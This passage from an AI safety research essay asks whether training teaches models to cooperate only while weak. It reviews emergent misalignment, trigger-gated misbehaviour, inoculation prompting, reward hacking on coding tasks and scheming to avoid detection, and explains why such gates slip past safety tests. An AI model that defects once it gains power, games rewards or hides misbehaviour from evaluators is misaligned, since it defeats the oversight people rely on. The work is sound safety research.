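the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. Averaged over behaviors and data sets, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The near-zero result may be a matter of method. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters could change how it combines information across a text in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks. But control models trained on the same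 prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone doesn't produce the effect.

The usual eight questions also miss a lot. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on the new scale. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, argue more broadly that unclear concepts, fragile data sets and too few causal tests lead researchers to read too much into models' behavior.

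Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that a model's apparent rapid realignment was largely due to answer length. They trained the model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign it almost at once, and a second round of risky advice then failed to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Answer length is unlikely to explain the gap that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found, because their narrow and general models learned from the same medical answers.

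Some newer work supports the idea that training tends toward the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but became less broadly misaligned. On the larger sets of test questions, no run scored more than about 4 points out of 100 better on alignment than a run with a higher training loss. Changing how training approached a solution apparently did not change the kind of solution it reached.

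The behavior spreads more to new situations that resemble the training situation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured, before any harmful fine-tuning, the distance between a model's internal representation of each test prompt and the average for its training prompts. Prompts at a greater distance tended to get less harmful answers after the fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts changed in more similar ways. Both results roughly match the transfer formula for the two-weight model.

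The form of the request also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes of format cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average across the models and data sets they tested. They also question whether misalignment has a single direction. When they removed the direction associated with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent. The "general" solution may therefore apply mainly to questions that resemble requests for advice.

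The size of the adapter might matter too. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) suggests that a small adapter has too little room to learn a specific skill, so training amplifies a personality the model already has. Cundy tried 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512 and found that misalignment peaked at around 50. But the rates were only about 2 percent, and most of the effect came from two questions. Misalignment also persisted at high ranks, where this explanation predicts it should disappear. If the explanation is partly right, though, a model trained with more capacity could learn a gate more readily than the experiments with small adapters suggest.

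### When a constant cue becomes a gate

The strongest evidence against a general preference for unrestricted behavior is Saxena's *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). He fine-tuned three models on harmful advice, ending every prompt with the same instruction to put the answer between a pair of tags. The training contained no good answers and no prompts without the instruction, so a model had no more reason to make its behavior depend on the instruction than a weak AI has to make its cooperation depend on weakness.

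All three models made it depend on the instruction anyway.

| Model trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions with the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

The general questions were unrelated to medicine, so the harmful behavior had spread to other topics, but it still depended on the instruction. Rewording the instruction reduced misalignment in Qwen to 10 or 11 percent, so the behavior did not depend only on the exact words. In another version, the prompts told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and a request to begin with "it quacks like a duck" produced at least as much misalignment.

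The instruction confined the misalignment less well when the training data was risky financial advice. These models gave misaligned answers to 6 to 16 percent of general questions without the instruction, compared with 21 to 40 percent with it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are harder to contain because they overlap more with general knowledge. He used low-rank adapters and the usual eight questions, so the criticisms of those methods apply here too. But *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports the same kind of effect in another setting. Training with fixed and arbitrary prompts kept learned traits from appearing without those prompts, and rephrasing the prompts during training reduced this effect.

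A possible explanation is that a network ties new behavior to whatever stands out most in its training data. Medical questions look much like other questions that users ask, so a change made for one affects the others. An odd instruction at the end of every prompt is much more distinctive, and gradient descent can attach the behavior to it. The sparse solution in the diagonal networks also relied on power when power was the strongest feature. Saxena leaves the mechanism open, and this explanation needs testing.

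### What carries over to cooperation

Like the medical model, an AI that learns to cooperate while weak has no contrasting cases in its training data. If cooperation generalizes as harmful advice did, the AI will also cooperate when it is strong. Li's results suggest that this is more likely in a familiar situation, such as the one the accounts assistant faces after the handover, than after an escape from the developer's servers.

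It is harder to tell whether power acts more like a topic or like Saxena's instruction. Power is abstract, and a model might hardly represent it while doing the accounts. But the visible signs of power can be distinctive. For example, the approval request on the assistant's screen is the kind of constant cue that became a gate in Saxena's models.

The experiments also taught harm rather than cooperation. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, discussed the possibility that good behavior might generalize too. But the two cases may not be symmetrical. Someone who quietly gives patients dangerous advice is probably a bad person in other ways. Obeying a supervisor who can dismiss you is much weaker evidence of character, because loyal people and opportunists both do it. If training selects a character from human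 writing, bad medical advice would point to a villain more clearly than supervised cooperation would point to a loyal servant. The treacherous servant is also a familiar personality, so it may not be as hard for models to learn as an arbitrary condition like a password. Training examples in which an AI is honest to its own disadvantage, when it could easily have got away with lying, should better distinguish the loyal servant from the treacherous one.

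The models in these experiments had already been fine-tuned for chat, so bad behavior spread even though it had to override good behavior that the models had learned on other subjects. Cooperation might spread more easily, since it would have no opposing behavior to override unless pretraining had left a tendency to defect. But some of the apparent spread may be forgetting. Zhang and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning can damage recent safety training and bring back patterns from pretraining. On the larger question sets, they found a modest correlation, about 0.30, between how harmless a misaligned model's answers were and how harmless the pretrained model's answers to the same questions had been. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that bad behavior also spreads in models without safety training, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The experiments are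 less reassuring to the extent that forgetting explains the spread, because cooperation would belong to the late training that models forget.

Even a strong preference for unrestricted behavior would do little to prevent calculated cooperation, which needs no separate condition. The medical experiments compare a behavior with the same behavior restricted by a condition, and they don't test a different goal. Training that favors general solutions could favor a general desire for money as readily as it favors honesty.

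## How much rewarded defection does it take for a conditional policy to win?

In the cases so far, training never rewarded the AI for defecting, but developers might reward defection by accident. For example, some episodes might make the AI the only buyer in a simulated market and reward it for squeezing a supplier. The weakness-gated policy would then earn more reward than the unconditional one. An ideal Bayesian learner may need only four such episodes to favor the gated policy, whereas a simple reinforcement learner can keep the unconditional policy even when these episodes make up 30 percent of its training.

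### Four examples for an ideal learner

Suppose the gate adds k bits to the policy's description, so that the gated policy starts out 2^k times less likely. Suppose also that each policy errs at rate e, meaning that it takes the action it prescribes with probability 1 − e and the other action with probability e. Each example of rewarded defection under strength is then (1 − e)/e times more probable under the gated policy. The gated policy overtakes the unconditional one when the number of these examples, n, satisfies

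n > k / log2((1 − e)/e).

With k = 20 and e = 0.01, the odds against the gated policy start at 1,048,576 to 1, and each example multiplies the odds in its favor by 99. Three examples multiply them by 970,299, which is not quite enough to favor the gated policy. A fourth puts it ahead by about 92 to 1.

| Cost of the gate | Examples needed if e = 0.01 | If e = 0.1 | If e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 4 | 7 | 35 |
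| 44 bits | 7 | 14 | 76 |
| 1,000 bits | 151 | 316 | 1,710 |

Examples in which the AI is weak don't enter the formula, because both policies predict cooperation there. Four rewarded defections are therefore enough whether the AI has seen a hundred or a billion examples of cooperation under weakness. An example of rewarded cooperation under strength would cancel one of the four.

Small transformers trade accuracy against simplicity in a similar way, but evidence affects them more slowly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of tasks that a model could either memorize or solve by a general method. Memorizing fit the training data better but took a longer description. They modeled the log-odds in favor of memorizing as

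γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the average loss that memorizing saves, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. After they had fitted three constants, the formula predicted the models' behavior almost perfectly throughout training.

If the same formula held for a gate, ΔL would be proportional to the share of training episodes that reward defection. With α = 0.5, halving that share would quadruple the training needed for the gate to break even, so training would have to include twice as many rewarded defections in total. For the ideal learner, the total would stay the same.

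Dilution matters less under a rule that Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, take from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks. The simpler but less accurate solution wins until n / ln n exceeds the more accurate one's extra complexity divided by its reduction in average loss, where n is now the total number of examples. Suppose the gate adds 10 to the theory's measure of complexity and e is 0.01. The conditional policy needs about 16 rewarded defections to win if they make up 1 percent of the data, and about 22 if they make up 0.1 percent.

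### A reinforcement learner with two contexts

The answer can be very different under reinforcement learning. In an appendix to *Connect the Dots*, a paper on training agents that adapt to their surroundings, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze a model with only four parameters. In each episode, the model sees one of two contexts, represented by the number pairs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and picks one of two actions. The right action depends on the context and earns 0.6, while the wrong one earns 0.4.

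We can read the first context as one where the AI is weak and cooperation is rewarded, and the second as one where it is strong and defection is rewarded, though the paper doesn't discuss cooperation or power.

If z1 and z2 are the two numbers the model sees, its log-odds of cooperating are

w1 · z1 − w2 · z2 + b1 − b2.

The weights w1 and w2 let the model respond to the context, while b1 and b2 shift its behavior equally in both. If ρ is the share of weak episodes, the average reward is

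0.4 + 0.2 · [ρ · P(cooperate when weak) + (1 − ρ) · P(defect when strong)].

Chen and colleagues train the model with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned. On average, weak episodes push the model toward cooperating and strong ones push it toward defecting. The strength of each push is the product of the context's share, the reward gap of 0.2, and p(1 − p), where p is the model's current chance of taking the right action in that context.

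Training in one context also changes behavior in the other. The sensitivities of the log-odds to the four parameters are (0.6, −0.4, 1, −1) when the model is weak and (0.4, −0.6, 1, −1) when it is strong. The dot product of either list with itself is 2.52, and the dot product of the two lists is 2.48. If all episodes are weak, the transfer formula gives 2.48/2.52, or about 98 percent. A model that has learned to cooperate with log-odds of 4 when weak will have log-odds of 3.94 when strong, even though it was never trained while strong.

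When weak and strong contexts are equally common, their effects on the shared preference cancel, and only the part of the policy that depends on context grows. The model eventually cooperates whenever it is weak and defects whenever it is strong.

When 80 percent of episodes are weak and 20 percent are strong, the model learns to cooperate in both contexts, even though defecting would earn it more when it is strong. Chen and colleagues checked this with sampled episodes, using 128 per update for 800,000 updates, and the results followed the equations with small fluctuations. According to the equations, by the end of such a run the model cooperates more than 99.9 percent of the time when strong.

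The gated policy wins eventually, because the log-odds of the right action grow without limit both when weak and when strong. In the very long run, they approach ln(ρt/125) when weak and ln((1 − ρ)t/125) when strong, where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. But a rough calculation from the same equations suggests that cooperation when strong would fall below 50 percent only after about 5 × 10^15 updates, billions of times as many as in the experiment.

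Weight decay makes the outcome permanent. Chen and colleagues added decay of strength 0.0001 and trained the model at 11 values of ρ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At shares of 0.3 and below or 0.7 and above, the model strongly favored one action in both contexts. From 0.4 to 0.6, it remained sensitive to context. Solving their equations for the point where training settles gives these rates:

| Weak to strong episodes | Cooperation when weak | Cooperation when strong |
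|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 70:30 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 60:40 | 94% | 9% |
| 50:50 | 93% | 7% |
| 40:60 | 91% | 6% |
| 30:70 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The change between 70:30 and 60:40 is abrupt. A developer who gradually raised the share of rewarded defection might see almost no effect up to 30 percent and then get a conditional policy at 40 percent. At 70 percent the policy is no longer conditional, because the model defects even when it is weak.

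### Why the two answers differ

The ideal learner compares finished policies and applies a single 20-bit penalty for the gate. The reinforcement learner builds the gate gradually, and every update also changes its shared preference. In this model, the shared preference responds 125 times as strongly as the gate to a push of the same size (2.52 + 2.48 = 5.00, against 2.52 − 2.48 = 0.04). Weight decay adds to the difference because it penalizes moving the log-odds apart in the two contexts 125 times as much as moving them the same distance together.

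That alone would not delay the gate for long. If the same model learned from examples that stated the right action, with the same 80:20 mixture and learning rate, its cooperation rate when strong would fall below 50 percent in fewer than 10,000 updates.

The bigger obstacle is that a reinforcement learner has to try defecting before training can reward it. Suppose the model currently cooperates 99 percent of the time in both contexts. In supervised learning, each group of examples pushes the model in proportion to its share of the data times the remaining error. The strong examples push toward defection with 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, and the weak ones push toward cooperation with only 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so defection increases quickly. In reinforcement learning, p(1 − p) replaces the error, where p is the probability of the rewarded action. That probability is 0.01 in the strong context and 0.99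 in the weak one, so p(1 − p) is 0.0099 in both. The pushes then differ only by share of the data, 0.8 for cooperation against 0.2 for defection, and cooperation keeps increasing.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes this as a general fault of policy-gradient methods. They weight each context by the model's current chance of getting it right, whereas supervised learning weights all contexts equally. The imbalance persists even with infinitely many samples. In tests on handwritten digits, Osband's correction, which gives more weight to rare successes, closed about half the gap to supervised learning. It would probably make a gate easier to learn, because a rewarded defection by a model that nearly always cooperates is a rare success.

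In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) trace plateaus in reinforcement learning to the fact that an agent's behavior determines its future training data. This can force the agent to learn one thing at a time even when learning several in parallel would be better. An AI that learns to cooperate first may therefore collect very little evidence about the reward for defecting.

### What moves the threshold

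Rewarded defection at 30 percent had no effect on the reinforcement learner, but that figure can't be taken as a safe limit for real training because the threshold depends on several features of this small model.

The amount of rewarded defection needed depends partly on the size of the reward. In the two-context model, the reward gap multiplies the share of episodes that reward defection, so if the gap is four times as large, only a quarter as many episodes are needed. If defecting when strong raised the AI's reward by 0.8 instead of 0.2, an 80:20 mixture would act like a balanced one.

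Many language models, however, learn through GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026, *SimHack*). When only two rewards are possible, this cancels the size of the gap between them. If the groups are large, it also changes the strength of the push from p(1 − p) to the square root of p(1 − p). For a model that defects 1 percent of the time when strong, this makes the push toward defection about ten times as large as it would be without the division, given a reward gap of 1. GRPO could therefore make large rewards for defection less dangerous but rare attempts at defection more dangerous.

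*ReCon* (2026), which trains language models to handle two kinds of conflicting information, uses the average size of these adjusted rewards to measure how much each kind contributes to learning. Developers could measure the contribution of their strong episodes the same way, instead of only counting them.

Reward size matters again when developers penalize KL divergence from the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy is then a Bayesian update of the starting one. For two actions,

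new odds of defecting = old odds · e^(Δr/β),

where Δr is the extra reward for defecting and β the strength of the penalty. If the starting model cooperates 95 percent of the time when strong, defection becomes the likelier action once Δr exceeds β · ln 19, which is 0.29 for β = 0.1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same result for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on checkable answers. The formula contains no share of episodes because it describes the best policy for each prompt separately. As the two-context model shows, training may take extremely long to get there.

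The threshold also depends on how clearly the model's inputs distinguish the two contexts, which are nearly alike in Chen and colleagues' setup. If they were represented as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same rewards, the shared preference would respond only 5 times as strongly as the gate, instead of 125 times. At 80:20 and without weight decay, cooperation when strong would never rise much above 70 percent, and it would fall below 50 percent after roughly 7,000 updates instead of quadrillions.

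Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove a similar result for linear networks. The networks learn features of the larger groups in the data faster and are slow to learn features that separate similar-looking groups. Experiments with an image classifier, ResNet-18, supported the broader pattern. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also finds that the features a network uses depend on how easily it can extract them as well as how well they predict the answer. A language model may easily detect a condition like "you have sole control of the accounts" but hardly detect a gradual increase in what the AI could get away with.

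Longer training generally favors the more complicated policy. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes transformers that move from a simple solution to a more accurate and complex one during training, which resembles Bayesian learning although the training method isn't Bayesian. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks penalized complexity less, so a large model might need less training to learn a gate. But extra training won't produce a gate if weight decay has already made the model converge to unconditional cooperation.

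The order of training matters as well as its length. Deng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 325 times on coding problems with loopholes that let a model earn full reward by cheating, and recorded when cheating reached at least half of the model's attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not always reach that point sooner. Sampling more attempts per problem could make models reach it sooner, and putting easy problems first led them to it sooner than many other orders did. Orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed it by 96.6 percent on average. Because cheating was rewarded on every problem, these experiments show how a rare rewarded behavior spreads but don't show how a model learns to limit it to certain situations. They suggest that no single percentage of rewarded defection could serve as a threshold for every training run.

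The threshold may disappear if the model already has a gate. Suppose the two-context model starts out cooperating 88 percent of the time when weak and 12 percent when strong. Training at 80:20 without weight decay soon raises these rates to about 95 and 26 percent, then slowly strengthens the gate. This mixture therefore preserves an existing gate, even though it kept a model without one cooperative for quadrillions of updates. For the ideal learner, an existing distinction lowers k. If connecting that distinction to defection takes only 5 bits, a single example is enough at e = 0.01.

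Language models seem to reuse distinctions they have already learned. A single steering vector could confine bad advice to medical questions, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that one could also make a model's behavior depend on a trigger in the prompt. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models that switch language in response to a trigger. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of triggers that models learn from mixed training data, the parts of those models that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the parts that normally encode the output language.

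Even a slight tendency to defect before reinforcement learning can make a large difference, because it gives the training something to reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward through reinforcement learning alone. It then fine-tuned models that had not learned the exploit on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2 percent) showed it. These models still almost never cheated at first, but all of them learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent. A pretrained model that has read many stories about power and betrayal may be closer to these models than to one that starts with all its weights at zero.

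## Which condition do models learn when training mixes good and bad behavior?

In the two-context model, the episodes that rewarded defection differed from the rest only in power. In real training, they can also differ in subject, prompt layout and type of partner, and a model can tie its defection to any of these. Recent fine-tuning experiments suggest that models usually learn an obvious cue, which may not be the one their developers intended. They also show that a model can look well behaved in ordinary tests because the tests leave out the cue.

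### Recipes with poison in the fish

In *Conditional misalignment*, Jan Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes that contained poison only if the dish was fish or seafood. A recipe for baked cod, for example, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, while one for potato pierogi was safe. The poisoned recipes made up 10, 20 or 30 percent of the data. The team then asked the usual eight open questions about other subjects, each in an ordinary and a sea-related version. With 20 percent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave these shares of misaligned answers to three of them:

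| Question | Ordinary version | Sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| The user is bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |
| How to make a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Choose historical figures for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |

The team selected these three questions for display, so the results on them may overstate the average effect. The model scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less cleanly and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10 percent poisoned recipes.

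None of the three questions was a request for a recipe. The model had learned to misbehave generally when a conversation turned to the sea, not just to poison fish.

### Insecure code among ordinary chat

The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples looked different. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested them with and without an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. When 20 percent of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 percent of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code.

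Diluting the bad examples helped surprisingly little. With the instruction, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 25.0 percent when 90 percent of the training mixture was insecure code, barely higher than at 20 percent, and models trained on a mixture with only 5 percent still showed some misalignment. Other reminders of code also triggered misalignment, though a note that the user was a Python programmer had a weaker effect than a code template. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner, which few safety testers would think to try.

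Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. The team first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, and with the coding instruction they fell to 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without it. The team emphasizes that misalignment still depended on the instruction, but the effect had become very weak. In the mixture, the insecure code kept reinforcing this dependence throughout training, whereas in the second experiment nothing reinforced it after the first stage. That may explain the difference, although the amounts of data also differed. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misalignment remained under the coding instruction even after about 43,000 chat examples.

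### Asking for the bad behavior

Developers can't always find and remove the bad examples in their training data. Anthropic describes a workaround called inoculation prompting, in which each training prompt includes an explicit instruction to produce the bad behavior. A model that cheats on tests because it was told to should stop cheating when the instruction is removed.

In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the instruction often became a condition for misbehavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers when told that it was a maximally truth-seeking AI. This prompt did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

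Another experiment placed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, among 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained this way gave their name as Hitler in 31 percent of tests that repeated the format of those answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in nine of ten models. But when the researchers put the instruction back, those nine identified as Hitler almost every time, and often did so even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

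In that last result, the model seems to have reacted to the topic of the instruction rather than the actual request. A model with a similar gate for power might likewise defect whenever a prompt discusses who is in charge, even if the prompt states that people are.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that models can also learn to make a behavior depend on an irrelevant prompt, but the effect is hard to predict. In a setup that taught models to write Spanish in capital letters, irrelevant prompts instead made the traits generalize more.

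Two features of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers and using written reasoning, seem to weaken these gates. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from examples it had written itself, the exact training instruction led to misaligned answers on other subjects 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the examples. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect. Including reasoning in the examples reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. But keeping only the empty reasoning tags still reduced it to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

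### How contrast builds a gate

A model with two weights shows why mixed data produces a cleaner gate than bad data alone. Let the log-odds of misbehaving be

b + w · c,

where c is 1 if the prompt contains a cue, such as code, and 0 if it doesn't. Before fine-tuning, b is −4 and w is 0, so the model misbehaves 2 percent of the time.

Suppose first that all the training examples are bad and contain the cue. Gradient descent then raises b and w by equal amounts. When the log-odds with the cue reach 4, b is 0 and w is 4, so the model misbehaves 98 percent of the time with the cue and 50 percent without it.

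Adding good examples without the cue holds b near −4, so w has to rise to 8 to fit the bad examples, which makes the gate twice as strong. The model still misbehaves 98 percent of the time with the cue but only 2 percent of the time without it, so anyone who tests only without the cue will think they have removed the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of ordinary questions and 65 percent of questions that evoked coding. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data cut the rate on ordinary questions almost to zero, but the rate on questions that evoked coding fell much less.

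If several cues separate the bad examples from the good ones, the model relies mostly on the strongest. Suppose episodes that reward defection differ from the others in both format and power, and the network's feature for format is three times as large as the one for power. Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its feature, so format contributes nine times as much to the required change in log-odds as power does, or 7.2 of the 8 points. The model will then defect 96 percent of the time in the same format without power, but 4 percent of the time when it has power in an unfamiliar format.

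Models can also respond to a cue that doesn't separate good training examples from bad ones. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) repeated the fish experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 20 percent of the recipes poisoned. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4 percent of ordinary questions, 17.8 percent after a mention of the sea, and 25.3 percent after a mention of cooking. Cooking was a poor predictor of bad behavior in training, since most of the recipes were safe, but it was present in every example, like the formatting instruction in Saxena's experiments. A developer who knew which recipes were poisoned would have tested for the sea cue and missed the stronger one.

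Mai and Kaczér also tested directly whether the missing contrast causes the gate. They fine-tuned the model on bad advice about security, law or medicine, then asked it unrelated questions, each preceded by a sentence that mentioned the field. For instance, a user might say they were changing the company's passwords and then ask how to make a quick buck.

| Training data | Security | Law | Medicine |
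|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| With 20% harmless examples added | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Same, but half begin with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Same, but half begin with a sentence from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The figures are shares of misaligned answers. In the last row, a complaint about security alerts on a laptop might come before a harmless question about a film character's Instagram account, and the answer stays the same. Repeating harmless examples without such a sentence didn't help. Everyday sentences accounted for much of the improvement, perhaps because they taught the model to answer the request and pay less attention to what came before it.

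The model still gave misaligned answers to 93 to 99 percent of direct requests for advice in its field. Its misbehavior now depended on what the user was asking for, and no longer on a passing mention of the subject. The model could evidently learn this more precise condition, but didn't while a cruder one fit the data.

### Why the restricted behavior seemed hard to learn

These results appear to conflict with those of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who needed a special penalty to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. Their training data had no good answers on other subjects, so nothing rewarded the model for learning that limit. This explains only part of the conflict, because general misalignment also appeared when they mixed in good advice on other subjects.

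Models can learn to misbehave mainly under a particular condition even when training includes no good examples for contrast. Saxena found this in models trained with a formatting instruction, and adding good medical answers without the instruction hardly changed the result. His models gave misaligned answers 11.8 to 21.8 percent of the time with the instruction and at most 0.5 percent of the time without it.

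How much the cue stands out probably also matters. Saxena's instruction was odd, and code looks very different from chat. In the mixtures that Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried, the good and bad examples were both advice and differed only in subject. The fish recipes also differed from the others only in subject, and the gate produced fairly low rates and leaked in GPT-4.1. But Mai and Kaczér obtained a strong medical gate by adding general requests to bad medical advice. The experiments used different models, proportions and kinds of good example, so we can't tell from them which difference was decisive.

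The two studies also restricted different things. Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, while the models in *Conditional misalignment* became bad in general whenever the cue appeared. Switching between two whole characters may be easier for a network to learn than being harmful in only one field. Weakness-gated cooperation is closer to switching characters, since the AI would defect quite generally once it was strong. The difficulty of learning narrow harm is therefore weaker evidence against models learning weakness-gated cooperation than it first appears.

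### Which cue would mark rewarded defection?

Whether mixed training teaches a model to cooperate only when it is weak depends on how the tasks that reward defection differ from those that reward cooperation. The two sets of tasks rarely differ only in how much power the model has, and often they don't differ in power at all.

| Task that could reward defection | Does power set it apart? | Does the partner? | Does the format? |
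|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive games | Rarely, since the sides usually start even | Yes, a declared opponent | Yes, with rules, moves and scores |
| Negotiation against a weaker party | Yes, if partners in other tasks are as strong as the AI or stronger | Often, a stranger instead of the user | Partly, with offers and prices |
| Undetected cheating on coding tasks | Hardly, though oversight is weaker | Hardly, since a program does the grading | Yes, with code and tests |

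Many competitive games don't involve defection. Beating someone at chess, for example, doesn't deprive them of anything they would have gained from cooperation. But a game that rewards a player for betraying an ally does teach defection, and the model probably learns to defect when its partner is a rival or when the text describes a game. It may also defect outside those conditions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on entirely acceptable behavior can cause harm in another context if the model represents the two contexts similarly. A model that has learned to bluff in a card game might therefore bluff in a business negotiation.

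Models can also learn to cooperate depending on how their partner behaves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment to train Qwen-2.5-7B on games including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The trained model cooperated with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected, which is reciprocity rather than weakness-dependent cooperation.

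Negotiation is the most worrying case, especially if training includes both strong and weak positions. Suppose an AI earns more by dealing fairly with a supplier that has other buyers, and by squeezing one that has none. The format, subject and kind of partner are the same in both cases, so power is the only useful cue. If the AI instead always squeezes suppliers and always helps users, it can go by the kind of partner and ignore power.

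Format is the most likely cue for cheating on coding tasks, and developers are already accidentally training models to behave differently depending on format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes many odd failures to training data assembled from separate sets, each with its own style. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model knew the sum, but something about the question had apparently triggered a habit of correcting people. The paper's method searches for such failures, so its results don't show how common they are in ordinary use.

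*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning at Anthropic, reports a format gate with more serious effects. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, after models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests. But up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this "context-dependent misalignment". More varied safety training worked better. Inoculation prompts reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, but the models were tested without those prompts, so the tests would not have revealed a gate that depended on them.

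A format gate can do the same damage as a weakness gate, because an AI usually has more power in agentic work than in chat. The accounts assistant, for example, pays bills by using software tools. But a format gate is easier to find. If the assistant defects whenever it uses tools, a test will reveal this while the finance director can still stop every payment. The same test will miss a weakness gate, because the assistant doesn't yet have the power that would trigger its defection.

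### Learning not to get caught

When cheating goes undetected in training, an AI might also learn a more general condition than the format of a coding task. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that rewards based only on what an AI visibly does will teach it to avoid getting caught. In practice, a penalty for stealing punishes only the stealing that somebody notices. Oversight is never perfect, so training will sometimes reward an AI for breaking a rule. Byrnes expects the AI to end up following rules except when it can get away with breaking them.

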